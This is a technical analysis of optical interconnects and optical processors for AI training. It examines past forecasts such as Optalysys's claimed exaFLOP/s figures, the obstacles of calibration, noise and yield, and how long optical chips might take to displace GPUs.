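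| Share of the step spent waiting | Link 2 times as fast | Link 9 times as fast | Instant link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.36 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.80 | 2.00 |

Part of the wait may be latency, which more bandwidth doesn't reduce. If latency makes up 1 of the 3 seconds, doubling the bandwidth brings the step down only to 9 seconds. The 10% lower latency that Lambda measured would save another tenth of a second.

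### Links that join accelerators directly

Engineers could gain more by using light for the fastest connections, whose speed now makes it impractical. NVLink, which runs entirely over copper, gives each GPU in a GB300 rack 7.2 terabits per second, compared with 0.8 from the network. Copper's short reach limits the group of GPUs connected at this speed to one or two racks. This matters because tensor parallelism needs links that fast. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model, connecting all GPUs at NVLink speed made the largest efficient training run 20 times as large.

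Pluggable optics would use too much power for the links between accelerators. Each GPU would need nine transceivers, each carrying 0.8 terabits per second and drawing 15 watts, for a total of 135 watts. The switches at the other end would need as many again. Co-packaged optics would reduce the 135 watts to about 49. Patel and colleagues therefore expect co-packaged optics to be used mainly for these links rather than for the wider network.

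So far these links are mostly plans. The companies developing them include Ayar Labs, Celestial AI and Lightmatter, whose optical processor ran BERT. Celestial AI hopes to reach annualized revenue of $1 billion by the end of 2028, and Patel and colleagues believe most of that would come from Amazon's Trainium 4 accelerator. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia turns to silicon photonics to supercharge next-gen AI clusters* that TSMC, which makes NVIDIA's chips, has a three-stage plan that ends with putting the optics inside the processor package.

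NVIDIA intends to keep using copper for these links into 2027 and 2028. Its planned Kyber rack holds 144 GPU packages, twice as many as today's racks, packed closely enough for copper to connect them all. The tight packing makes power delivery and cooling harder, but it avoids depending on millions of new optical parts. Broadcom is also still improving copper, and Broadcom (2026) offers cables with built-in amplifying electronics that reach up to 6 meters, three times as far as passive ones. Alduino, whose employer is testing the alternatives, asked how anyone would make something more reliable than a copper wire.

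Pluggable optics will also remain in use for now. The market research firm LightCounting, quoted by Broadcom (2026), expects manufacturers to ship more than 100 million of the fastest modules within five years.

### Optical circuit switches

An ordinary switch converts incoming light to electricity, reads the address on each packet of data, and converts the packet back to light. An optical circuit switch passes light from an incoming fiber to an outgoing one without converting it or reading addresses, so it works at any data rate and needs no transceivers of its own.

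One kind of optical circuit switch uses tiny mirrors that tilt to aim each beam at the chosen exit. Google connects blocks of its TPUs with these switches. If a machine in one block fails, the switches can connect a spare block instead. They can also rearrange the network for the next job without anyone moving a cable. The mirrors take milliseconds to move, which is fast enough for changes between jobs but much too slow for expert parallelism, where the destinations change with every batch of tokens. A circuit switch also can't read addresses, so it suits steady traffic between the same partners, such as a ring all-reduce.

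Light can also change paths inside a chip. A Mach-Zehnder interferometer acts as a switch with two inputs and two outputs when set to send all its light to one output or the other, and engineers can combine many of these into a larger switch. Switching takes 10 nanoseconds to 10 microseconds, depending on the type of phase shifter.

The drawback is lost light. In a common arrangement called a Beneš network, a signal crosses 5 interferometers in an 8-port switch and 13 in a 128-port switch. If each loses 5% of the light, the figure used in the estimates for optical processors, the signal loses 23% in the smaller switch and half in the larger one, before counting losses where the fibers meet the chip. The larger switch would need a laser twice as powerful to make up for this.

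This helps explain the gap in size between the two kinds of switch. Google's mirror switches have 136 ports, while a chip that the quantum computing company PsiQuantum presented in October 2026 has eight (Downing, 2026, *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch*). The chip is a laboratory prototype that loses less light than rival devices, and PsiQuantum is developing larger versions. The company has offered samples but disclosed no orders, according to Observer's *How PsiQuantum Executive Chairman Jeremy O’Brien Could Sell Optical Switches With AMD* (2026). In November AMD announced plans to buy a stake in PsiQuantum, and a competitor's chief executive suggested that AMD could help PsiQuantum find buyers for the switch.

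### Optical connections to memory

Accelerators keep their fastest memory beside the processor, where short electrical connections can carry enough data. The space around the chip therefore limits how much of this memory an accelerator can have. Optical links could let designers place more memory farther away without slowing it down, which would help most when a chatbot writes text.

Volantis, a San Francisco startup, has raised $88 million to build such a link and plans its first deliveries for 2027 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Volantis raises $88M for a photonic memory layer built for AI inference*). It aims to run models with more than 20 trillion parameters at up to 10,000 tokens per second for each user. These design goals are very ambitious. Even if a model used only a twentieth of its weights for each token and stored them in 4 bits each, serving one user at that speed would require reading 5,000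 terabytes per second, the combined memory bandwidth of about 1,500 H100s.

### Lasers and indium phosphide

Silicon emits light very poorly, so manufacturers make most lasers for these links from another semiconductor, indium phosphide. China holds 70% of the supply, and the price of indium phosphide wafers had risen about 250% by June 2026, according to Stanciuc. Volantis plans to avoid the problem by using gallium arsenide lasers. The Netherlands is building a €153 million pilot line for indium phosphide chips, which should open in 2027.

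The industry also has to make far more lasers than it did for telephone and undersea cables. NVIDIA's co-packaged optics design reduces the number needed by using one laser for every four lanes instead of one per lane. If each of the 2.4 million transceivers at a large site has four lanes, this would cut the number of lasers from 9.6 million to 2.4 million. But a laser that feeds four lanes has to be more powerful, which makes it harder to manufacture without defects. The Dutch startup Photon Bridge proposes combining the light of several weaker lasers instead. It plans to deliver samples in 2027 and prepare for volume production from 2028, according to Tech.eu. Photon Bridge warns that lasers will become the next bottleneck. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but TrendForce also lists optical parts among the constraints on co-packaged switches.

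TrendForce is also concerned about packaging capacity. Attaching optical engines to a switch chip uses advanced packaging capacity that manufacturers also need for AI processors, so until they expand it, making more co-packaged switches could mean making fewer accelerators.

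## Forecasts that optical computers would replace GPUs, and how they turned out

Most bold forecasts about optical computing have been about using light to calculate, rather than to carry data. The British startup Optalysys made some of the boldest, and its forecasts included speeds and dates that are now easy to check.

### What Optalysys promised

In August 2014 Optalysys said it was months away from demonstrating an optical processor that would run at over 340 gigaFLOP/s, according to OPLI's *Light-speed computing now only months away* (2014). It planned to follow this with two products in 2017. A unit for analyzing large datasets would start at 1.32 petaFLOP/s and pass 300 petaFLOP/s by 2020. A "solver" for simulations, such as the flow of air around a car, would start at 9 petaFLOP/s and reach 17.1 exaFLOP/s by 2020. Optalysys expected an exaFLOP/s machine to fit on a desk and cost about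 £2,100 a year to run. China's Tianhe-2, then the fastest supercomputer, ran at about 34 petaFLOP/s and cost $21 million a year to run. Engadget's *Desktop-sized laser supercomputers could be coming by 2020* (2014) called the plan "pretty pie-in-the-sky at this point".

Optalysys's prototype was only a few months late. insideHPC's *Optalysys Develops Prototype Optical Processing System* (April 2015) reported that it ran at the equivalent of 320 gigaFLOP/s. Optalysys still expected 9 petaFLOP/s in 2017 and "multiple exaFLOPs by 2020".

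The blog Next Big Future compared these plans with Baidu's use of GPUs for deep learning. The comparison would have made sense if the 17.1 exaFLOP/s had been ordinary arithmetic, because one desktop machine at full speed could then have done the largest training run known in 2024 in 34 days.

### Where the FLOP/s came from

The speeds counted "equivalent" operations, meaning the number a digital computer would need to get the same result. Next Big Future worked this out as

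500 × 500 pixels × 20 frames per second × 8,000 operations per pixel = 40 gigaFLOP/s.

PC Perspective's *Optalysys GENESYS Optical Co-Processor Announced* (2016) gives the same resolution and frame rate for Optalysys's first demonstrator. The blog then assumed larger panels and higher frame rates to project 17 exaFLOP/s by 2020. A further step raised the projection to 240 zettaFLOP/s (2.4 × 10²³), enough to finish that training run in three and a half minutes.

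The blog's figure of 8,000 FLOP per pixel probably assumes a very slow way of computing the two-dimensional Fourier transform that the optical device performs. A digital computer can compute the transform directly, first along every row of the image and then along every column. For a 500 × 500 image, each pixel then takes 500 + 500 multiply-accumulates on complex numbers, at 8 FLOP each, or 8,000 FLOP in total. Programmers instead use the fast Fourier transform, which reuses intermediate results and takes about 5 × log₂(number of pixels) FLOP per pixel, or about 90 for this image.

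By this count, the demonstrator was equivalent to a 0.45-gigaFLOP/s computer. *The Data Conversion Bottleneck in Analog Computing Accelerators* (Meech, Tsoutsouras and Stanley-Marbell, 2023) reports a similar speed for a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap hobbyist computer. Running unoptimized code, it did a 1,024 × 768 transform in 0.219 seconds, or about 0.35 gigaFLOP/s.

Larger panels widen the gap between the two counts, because the direct method's operations per pixel grow with the panel's width, while the fast method's grow only with the logarithm of the panel's size. The table assumes one transform per frame. The second row uses the camera that Optalysys had by 2019, and the third shows one combination that would reach the 2020 forecast.

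| Pixels | Frames per second | Speed by the direct method | Speed by the fast method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 × 500 | 20 | 40 gigaFLOP/s | 0.45 gigaFLOP/s |
| 4,096 × 3,072 | 100 | 72 teraFLOP/s | 150 gigaFLOP/s |
| 100,000 × 100,000 | 1,070 | 17.1 exaFLOP/s | 1.8 petaFLOP/s |

So in the last row, a factor of almost 10,000 comes from choosing a slow digital method for the comparison.

Nobody could have built that panel by 2020 either. It would have 10 billion pixels, about a thousand times as many as the largest modulators McMahon found on sale. With pixels 4 micrometers wide, it would measure 40 centimeters across, and the optics would have to stay accurate to a fraction of a wavelength across that width. At one byte per pixel, the electronics would have to supply 10.7 terabytes per second, more than three H100s combined can read from their memories. If each pixel accounted for only 8,000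 operations regardless of the panel's size, meeting the same forecast would require 2,100 terabytes per second.

Most of the remaining operations wouldn't be useful for training. An image network typically uses filters of 3 × 3 weights, which take 18 FLOP per pixel. An optical device can apply a filter as large as the image just as quickly, but the network doesn't need one. On this task the demonstrator's useful speed would have been about 0.09 gigaFLOP/s. A language model would benefit even less, because its large weight matrices aren't convolutions.

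### The weather project

Optalysys got a serious test in ESCAPE, a European project led by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The project's engineers tried to speed up time-consuming parts of weather models by running them on different hardware. Optalysys worked on the spectral transform, which turns values on a map into a sum of wave patterns. For the whole globe, this takes a Fourier transform from west to east and a related calculation, the Legendre transform, from north to south.

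*Performance report and optimized implementation of Weather & Climate Dwarfs on GPU* (Mazauric, Raffin and colleagues, 2017) describes two optical designs. The first compares the weather data with one wave pattern at a time and reads the result from the brightness of a single pixel in the camera image, so the calculations for all the other pixels are wasted. The second uses cylindrical lenses to do the whole Fourier part at once, so each frame gives a full set of results for one Legendre pattern. It still needs a new filter for every pattern, and panels with many brightness levels could change filters only about 100 times a second. Two-level panels might have allowed 20,000 patterns a second, but with much coarser filters.

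Accuracy was also a problem. A pixel on the panel couldn't set the brightness and phase of the light independently, so the engineers had to use the closest setting available. For some filters, the closest match was a blank panel. The camera recorded only the light's power, so finding the sign of a result took extra measurements and calculation. Getting accurate numbers from the second design was "still a work-in-progress" at the end of 2017, the year Optalysys had planned to sell a 9-petaFLOP/s machine.

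Even a perfect optical device might not have helped the weather forecasters much, because the main obstacle in the spectral transform was exchanging data between processors, and higher resolution would have meant exchanging more. Optalysys makes this point in its own contribution to the report, which is a good reason to believe it. In the same project, engineers made the GPU version of the transform 23 times as fast as their first attempt, largely by reorganizing how the program stored and moved data.

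Two years later, *The ESCAPE project* (Müller, Deconinck and colleagues, 2019) compared CPUs with an estimate for the optical processor on a simpler transform used in regional forecasts. The optical processor would use much less energy but take longer, because only the slow panels were precise enough. That made it too slow for forecasts with a deadline. The comparison didn't include GPUs, but on the global transform, four NVIDIA V100s were faster than the Cray supercomputer's CPUs and used less than a tenth of the energy.

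By then Optalysys had built a circuit board that let an ordinary computer control its panels and cameras, and had put the processor in a box about the size of a GPU. But the processor was far slower than promised. Even by the direct method in the table, one camera's 72 teraFLOP/s is less than a hundredth of the 9 petaFLOP/s planned for 2017.

### From neural networks to encrypted data

Optalysys concluded from the ESCAPE work that its processor suited tasks that tolerate errors, and it named deep learning as the most promising of these. In March 2018 the company claimed to have run a convolutional neural network on its optical processor for the first time. *Optalysys Claims AI Breakthrough Using Optical Processing Technology* (Feldman, 2018) noted that the company gave few details.

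Meech and colleagues later tested how much any device of this kind could help. They built one from a laser, a liquid-crystal panel and a camera, and found that it took 23.8 times as long as software on the Raspberry Pi that controlled it. It spent 99.6% of the time moving data in and out. Their parts were designed to update displays 60 times a second, so this isn't a fair test of specialized hardware. They avoided this problem in a second test by running 27 programs on a laptop and calculating how fast each would be if Fourier transforms and convolutions took no time.

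| Program | Share of time in transforms and convolutions | Greatest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution only | 99.4% | 159 |
| Fourier transform only | 97.8% | 45 |
| Running a small image network | 63% | 2.7 |
| Training a small image network | 11% | 1.12 |
| Median of all 27 programs | | 1.9 |

The figure for training is probably too low. Meech and colleagues identified convolutions by function name, but PyTorch runs the backward pass inside a function with a general name, so they may have missed the convolutions there. Most of the 27 programs were simulations of optics, so the median is weak evidence about AI. Running a network involves no backward pass, so the 2.7 for that isn't affected by the missed convolutions, and it is still modest for a device that takes no time.

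They argue that a new accelerator has to be about ten times better at something customers care about to repay the cost and risk of developing it. This threshold is only a rule of thumb from a business book, but it could explain why, as they observed, startups in this field "repeatedly pivot" to new applications when the gain on the old one turns out to be too small.

After working on airflow, DNA searches, weather and image recognition, Optalysys turned to fully homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. For example, a hospital could have another company analyze its patients' records without letting that company read them. *FHE at the speed of light* (Michel, 2021) puts these calculations at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times slower than the same ones on unencrypted data. Much of the work is multiplying very long polynomials, which programs can do with Fourier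 transforms, so an optical device that performs these transforms could take over a larger share of the work than in a neural network.

The hardware also changed. Optalysys (2022) said in a presentation that it was moving to much smaller devices on chips. The company has since raised another £23 million (*Optalysys eyes US expansion with £23M*) and has put early forms of its encryption technology into servers called LightLocker. It still mentions generative AI as a use, but Optics & Photonics News' *Optalysys Raises US$31 Million to Push Photonics Computing Toward Cloud Infrastructure* reports that the company sees secure computing as its near-term advantage.

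Optalysys has also changed its account of what limits computers. Bergamaschi (2026) argues in *When Data Movement Becomes the Bottleneck in Modern Workloads* that moving data now holds back encrypted computing and AI more than arithmetic does. He works for Optalysys, whose new chips are supposed to process data while moving it, so he has an interest in the claim. But the claim agrees with what the company found in the weather project nine years earlier.

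### Lightmatter puts links first

Lightmatter's forecast was much more modest. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2021 that the company had a prototype and expected to start selling an optical accelerator board that year. In 2022 its founder, Nicholas Harris, gave a talk at the chip conference Hot Chips about a different product, Passage, which connects chips with light. When Lightmatter described its processor in *Nature* in 2025, four years after the planned sales date, it presented the processor as a research result, and its main business had become optical links between chips.

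The processor ran BERT and ResNet with good accuracy, but links were probably easier to sell because customers can add them to a cluster without giving up their GPUs. Lightmatter lists memory and interconnect among the areas where computing needs breakthroughs.

### How much two cases can show

The Optalysys case is a good reason to ignore speeds in "equivalent" operations unless the company also says which digital method it compared against and how much of the result a user needs. It also suggests asking early how data will get in and out of the computer. We can conclude less from Lightmatter's case. Its working prototype didn't lead to a product on the planned date, but that is common with new hardware.

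We can't infer from these two cases how often optical computing companies fail. They stand out because both companies publicly promised results by specific dates, and a company that set modest goals or closed quietly would have attracted less attention. Both companies also survived by changing direction, even though their forecasts failed. Makers of electronic chips have struggled against NVIDIA as well. Meech and colleagues cite Graphcore, a British company whose AI processors were entirely electronic, to show how risky any new accelerator is. Blaming optics in particular would require comparing a full list of optical startups with a similar list of electronic ones.

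### Forecasts that are still open

Q.ANT's next product is due in the second half of 2027. To make its demonstrations convincing, the company would have to publish model sizes, accuracy and power use. For a system that includes a GPU, it would also have to publish how fast that GPU runs the same network alone. Q.ANT offers its processors as additions to GPUs, so it could meet its date and sell well without replacing any GPUs.

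The American startup Neurophos is developing much smaller optical modulators so that a chip can hold a larger array, which would spread the energy used for conversion over more multiplications. Neurophos would have to show that the array maintains its precision at full size and speed, because converters with more bits would use up much of the energy saved.

Lumai, a spin-out from the University of Oxford, sends light through open space instead of through channels on a chip. Earlier systems of this kind could hold large matrices but were slow to change their weights, so the relevant measure is speed on a complete network, including the time spent loading weights.

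The market research firm Yole Group expects optical processors to be first deployed in 2028. That forecast would come true if a few customers used them to run small networks that had already been trained. For training, a meaningful result would be to train a language model from scratch, using light to compute the matrix products, and reach the same loss as on GPUs, with time and energy measured for the whole system.

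## What moving training off GPUs would involve

Even if someone trained a language model from scratch on optical hardware, developers would still have to move their largest training runs to it. Google, Amazon and Baidu have moved large training runs off GPUs, but only to other electronic chips. Their experience gives a rough idea of how long that easier move takes.

### Google's, Amazon's and Baidu's own chips

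Google began using its first TPU in 2015, but that chip could only run trained networks. A version that could also train them followed in 2017. Baidu announced its Kunlun chips in 2018, and Amazon announced Trainium, its training chip, in 2020. The table gives an early large training run on each company's chips.

| Chip | First version | Large training run | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | 2015 | PaLM, 540 billion parameters, 6,144 chips (2022) | 7 years |
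| Amazon Trainium | 2020 | HLAT, up to 70 billion parameters, 4,096 chips (2024) | 4 years |
| Baidu Kunlun | 2018 | Qianfan-VL, up to 70 billion parameters, over 5,000 chips (2025) | 7 years |

The gaps exist partly because hardly anyone wanted to train a model of PaLM's size in 2017. All three chips have since reached a large scale. In October 2025, Anthropic agreed to use up to a million TPUs, and Amazon said that the cluster it was building for Anthropic had nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips. The cluster's main site, New Carlisle, is the largest AI data center in Epoch AI's ranking, and its main processors are not GPUs.

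Baidu has moved only some of its training off GPUs. It announced a cluster of 30,000 third-generation Kunlun chips in April 2025 and trained its Qianfan-VL models, which handle images and text, on Kunlun chips. But it trained ERNIE 4.5, its main family of language models that year, on NVIDIA GPUs.

Routines written in CUDA don't run on any of these chips, so each company had to replace a lot of software. Google wrote XLA, a compiler that turns a description of a network into instructions for a TPU. Amazon wrote a compiler and libraries called Neuron, and Baidu adapted PaddlePaddle, its own counterpart to PyTorch. None of the companies had to change what training computes, because all three chips do ordinary digital arithmetic. Engineers could check a new routine by comparing its output with a GPU's.

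### A recent move, for inference only

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, shows how much faster moving off GPUs has become. OpenAI and Broadcom announced it in June 2026 and said it went from design to production in nine months. The chip is for inference rather than training, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026).

OpenAI later reported that its Jalapeno chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt as the NVIDIA Blackwell systems it was compared with. OpenAI ran these tests itself, though on an outside firm's benchmark. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use* reports that engineers got two other companies' models, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5, running within two months of receiving the first samples. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, points out that larger and newer models are harder to get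 running on a new chip, and that NVIDIA and AMD had published results for such models.

Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, says in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* that engineers used OpenAI's coding models to write and optimize the chip's kernels (the routines that do the main calculations). This could also help the makers of optical processors, since a startup now needs fewer programmers to catch up with CUDA. But a model that writes kernels needs a reliable way to test them. Kernels are harder to test on an analog chip, where even a correct one gives a slightly different answer every time, than on a digital chip, where the right answer is known almost to the last bit.

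### Software that can handle analog errors

A compiler for an optical processor has to cut matrices into pieces that fit the array, decide when to load each piece, and keep the converters busy. It also has to predict how much error each choice adds. The 2026 review by Zhu and colleagues says that many designs lack a compiler that can do the scheduling, and that simple models of random noise don't describe the errors well. Errors in optical hardware are often correlated and can depend on the data.

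Correlation matters because training relies on errors canceling. If σ is the typical error in one product and ρ the correlation between any two errors, the typical error in a sum of n products is

σ × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)).

When 8,192 products are added, and each has an error with standard deviation σ, the error in the sum has a standard deviation of about 90σ if the errors are independent. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.01, it rises to about 824σ, roughly nine times as much. A small shared cause, such as a laser that dims slightly, can therefore do more harm than much larger independent noise. Testing one multiplication at a time would not reveal this correlation.

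Programmers at Daisytuner compiled an object detection model from PyTorch for Q.ANT's optical processor, according to StorageNewsletter. Q.ANT claims this was the first time anyone had compiled a model from a standard framework for optical hardware. The task was inference, so the compiler didn't have to handle a backward pass.

### Calibration during a run that lasts months

In *How photonic computing can move from promise to commercialization*, Ruti Ben-Shlomi, chief executive of the optical computing company LightSolver, lists misalignment, temperature changes and noise among the obstacles to selling optical computers, and says that feedback systems can correct many of these problems automatically. In a training cluster, though, the corrections have to happen on thousands of chips that wait for one another.

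Suppose each chip needs one minute of calibration an hour. If 10,000 chips calibrate at random times, about 167 are unavailable at any moment, so a synchronous job could not run without spares. If they all calibrate together, the cluster loses only 1.7% of its time. But each chip still drifts for an hour between calibrations. With 10-second steps, a drifting weight may push the gradient in the same direction for 360 updates in a row.

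Some optical weights also wear out. Phase-change materials hold a setting without power but survive only a limited number of changes, so Zhu and colleagues question whether they suit training. If a 64 × 64 array processes 5 billion vectors per second and loads a new piece of a matrix after every 8,192 tokens, each device changes its setting 610,000 times a second, or 4.7 trillion times in a 90-day training run.

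### Repeatable results and interchangeable chips

Faults would be harder to find on an optical processor, even if training coped with the noise. Baidu and DeepSeek relied on exactly repeatable runs to trace errors, and shot noise makes such runs impossible there. Repeating a calculation once on a digital chip can reveal a wrong bit, but an engineer would have to average about 900 repetitions on an optical processor to detect a constant error a tenth as large as the random noise. Averaging that many reduces the noise to a thirtieth of its original level, so the error is three times as large as the remaining noise.

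Repairs would be harder too. A technician can swap one H100 for another and reload the weights. Ashtiani and colleagues got their best results because the weights adapted to the flaws of one chip, and those weights might work less well on a replacement. This hardly matters in an experiment with a single chip, but a cluster that loses a processor every hour needs interchangeable chips. Manufacturers would therefore need to correct most of the flaws by calibration instead of relying on training to compensate for them.

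### Factories, yield and memory

Large arrays save the most energy, but they are also the hardest to make without defects. If each device works with probability q, all n devices on a chip work with probability qⁿ. If q is 99.99%, about two thirds of chips with 4,096 devices would be perfect, but almost no chips with a million devices would be. For 90% of the million-device chips to be perfect, only one device in 10 million could fail. Tom's Hardware reports that Neurophos says it has a 1,000 × 1,000 array on a chip and claims ten times the 4-bit performance of NVIDIA's newest 72-GPU system at similar power. The share of Neurophos's chips that work will matter as much as their speed. A few dead devices needn't ruin a chip, since a compiler could route work around them, much as NVIDIA sells GPUs with some cores switched off.

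Suppliers also have to be willing to expand. In *Jensen Huang*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, that the company's main advantage was its almost $100 billion in purchase commitments for chip production, memory and packaging. Huang replied that suppliers invest because they know he can sell what they make, and that nobody will build a supply chain for an architecture with little business. He has an interest in discouraging rivals, but the precedents support him, since Google, Amazon and Baidu could all promise to buy their own chips. An optical startup would need a customer of that size to promise to buy its chips.

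One advantage of optical circuits is that older factories can make them, because their devices are so large. NVIDIA's chips need TSMC's most advanced processes, and Patel cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that AI will use 86% of the capacity of one of these, N3, next year. But an optical processor still needs converters and memory, as well as lasers and advanced packaging, which already limit the supply of optical links.

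At 10 billion vectors per second, the 1,024 × 1,024 array from the worked example on energy takes in and puts out about 15 terabytes per second and needs another 1.3 terabytes per second for new weights. Together, these equal the memory bandwidth of five H100s. The array would do as much arithmetic as 21 H100s at their 16-bit peak, so it needs less bandwidth per operation than they have. On-chip memory could supply part of the data, but the array would still compete with GPUs for the same fast memory.

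### Three possible outcomes

An optical processor could become a co-processor that takes over some matrix products while GPUs do the rest. Its makers are mostly aiming for this. *Even OpenAI Is Pointing to Optical Computing. We've Already Built It* (Burr, 2026) calls Lumai's processor a complement to existing hardware, "not a rip-and-replace bet". Lumai designed it for prefill, the stage in which a language model reads the user's prompt. Prefill processes many tokens together, so it reuses weights much as training does. GPUs would then generate the answer one token at a time. Lumai claims to use about a tenth of the energy of comparable GPU systems per inference, on models with billions of parameters.

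Q.ANT has also announced its first commercial orders, through the cloud company IONOS, and says two German supercomputing centers are running its processors. Research centers often buy unusual hardware to study it, so these installations are weak evidence of an advantage. Repeat orders from companies that pay their own electricity bills would be much stronger evidence, especially if an independent test found that GPUs plus optical processors did more work per watt than GPUs alone.

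A chip that handles inference without GPUs would have to do more, including generating the answer, a step where memory limits the speed. The results for OpenAI's Jalapeño chip are a reasonable example of the evidence to ask for: named models, a public benchmark, power measured against current GPUs, and plans for gigawatt-scale deployment. Even a chip with such results wouldn't remove GPUs from inference. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, TechInsights expects OpenAI to put new and heavily used models on its own chip and leave existing services on NVIDIA's, because customers build their products around a particular model and keep using it for years.

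Full replacement in training means that developers stop buying GPUs for their largest runs. Good evidence of this would be a leading developer training its main model on optical hardware, choosing the same hardware for the next one, and buying fewer GPUs for training. A single successful run wouldn't be enough, since a company might do it for publicity or because it couldn't get enough GPUs. Optical chips could be used for inference first and training later, as the TPU was. But Google made the TPU suitable for training by adding circuits for a more flexible number format, whereas an optical chip would have to become precise enough to compute gradients and change its weights fast enough.

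### How long half of the installed compute would take

Suppose that the computing power bought each year is g times the previous year's, that chips retire after L years, and that optical chips make up a constant share s of purchases from some year on. After n years, up to L, their share of installed compute is

s × (1 − g⁻ⁿ) / (1 − g⁻ᴸ).

For example, suppose purchases double every year and chips last five years. If the latest year's purchases count as 1, the five years add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 = 1.94. The last three years make up 1.75 of that, so if 60% of those purchases were optical, optical chips supply 0.6 × 1.75 = 1.05, or 54% of the total. The table gives the number of years needed to pass half.

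| Yearly purchases | 60% optical | 80% optical | 100% optical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Growing 1.3 times a year | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Doubling | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Tripling | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The five-year figure is a guess. *Сэм Альтман рассказал, как OpenAI собирается автоматизировать строительство дата-центров* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the same period when he put the cost of building and running a gigawatt of computing at $70 billion. The growth rate of GPU purchases matters more. Patel said that NVIDIA had been more than tripling the computing power it supplied each year, and at that rate the existing stock of GPUs would protect their position for only about two years, compared with up to five if purchases stopped growing.

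But reaching a 60% share would take years. Suppose optical chips make up 0.1% of purchases in 2028, when Yole Group expects the first deployments, and their share doubles every year. They would pass half of purchases in 2037 and half of installed compute in 2038. If total purchases tripled every year, production of optical chips would have to grow sixfold every year, or about 10-million-fold between 2028 and 2037. This scenario is optimistic, because market shares usually grow more slowly as they get larger and because it counts chips for inference as well as training. Judging by the electronic precedents, the first large training run might come four to seven years after the first deployment, between 2032 and 2035. Almost all of the delay comes from developing the chips and expanding production, and very little from waiting for old GPUs to wear out.

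### Branwen's case for a hedge

In *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that companies spending over $100 billion on GPU clusters should hedge against a change in which hardware is best. The argument concerns how training divides into parallel work and does not mention optics. If developers moved toward searching over many possible answers, the work would become even more parallel and the clusters would still be useful. But a new method might need millions of small updates, each depending on the one before, which would leave most of the cluster idle.

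In that case, whoever had a single very fast processor would win. If it did each step 50 times as fast as a GPU, a run that took its owner six months would take a competitor using GPUs 25 years. Branwen puts the probability of this below 25%, but thinks it is worth spending more than $0.1 billion on a hedge. He suggests buying options on future chips from Cerebras, whose processors each take up most of a silicon wafer. If a $0.1 billion hedge would save $50 billion in the bad case, it pays for itself on average at any probability above 0.2%.

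The general argument applies to optical processors too, because a company can afford to test one long before it expects to need thousands. The specific scenario suits them less well because, although light has a short delay, small batches reduce the reuse of weights. In the worked example, loading a weight takes 88 picojoules, which is negligible when 8,192 tokens share it. With a single example of 100 tokens, loading takes 880 femtojoules per multiply-accumulate, twice what the B200 uses in total at its 8-bit peak. An optical chip would avoid this only if it held the whole model and could adjust each weight in place.

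### Flexible GPUs or a new kind of computer

People who expect GPUs to stay ahead mostly point to their flexibility. Specialized chips can be more efficient for an algorithm that doesn't change, but researchers keep changing theirs, and they can usually make a new idea run on a GPU with some extra programming. For example, optical interferometer meshes looked promising for the networks of 2016, which multiplied by fixed weights, but they didn't suit attention, which later became standard. But the TPU and Trainium are both more specialized than a GPU, and both train large models. Training seems to need a chip that can multiply any two matrices accurately and quickly, and it may not need much flexibility beyond that.

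Burr writes that Altman, in a July 2026 interview on the podcast Invest Like the Best, called today's computers fundamentally the wrong machines and pointed to optical computing as a later path to more intelligence per watt. Burr works for Lumai and cites a report by BigGo Finance instead of the recording. In 龙's Chinese summary of the interview, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, Altman's remark about 50-year-old computer designs refers to personal devices for an always-on AI assistant, not data-center chips. The podcast's episode notes list a 38-second segment on Jalapeño and none on optics, though a passing remark wouldn't necessarily appear there. Treating the reported comments as a forecast by OpenAI would be unwise.

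Altman's plans for cheaper computing are better documented. In another podcast that autumn, he described robots that would make chips and build data centers, and said that $20 billion per gigawatt over five years would be far more attractive than $70 billion. Electricity would account for about 5% of the $70 billion. A gigawatt for five years is 43.8 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $3.5 billion at an assumed 8 cents each. Halving the energy per calculation would save less than $2 billion. The benefit would be much larger for a company that can't get more power, because it could do twice as much work at the same site. SemiAnalysis says that OpenAI is in that position. But such a company would still have to buy the extra processors, so an optical chip would have to be cheap to make as well as efficient.

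## How growth in compute enters forecasts of AI capability

Forecasts of AI progress often start from how much computing power developers will have for training. Cheaper hardware and larger budgets increase that amount, while better algorithms reduce the amount needed for a given result. All three changes have been rapid. An optical processor would add to this growth, so its effect on a forecast depends on how quickly the other factors are changing when it becomes available.

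### Spending, hardware and algorithms

Forecasters often combine the three factors into effective compute:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency.

Training compute is spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which is the gain from better network designs and training methods since a reference year. If a developer spends three times as much, on chips that do 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, with methods that need half the compute for the same result, effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 1.5 × 2 = 9.

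Most rates in the table come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026. The algorithmic estimate comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). The last column is ln 10 / ln g, where g is the yearly growth factor.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Uncertainty | Time for a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | 4–6× (90% interval) | 1.4 years |
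| Cost of training them | 3.5× | Not given | 1.8 years |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.36–1.66× (90% interval) | 5.8 years |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3.5× | 1.9–37× (95% interval) | 1.8 years |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | Not given | 2.5 years |

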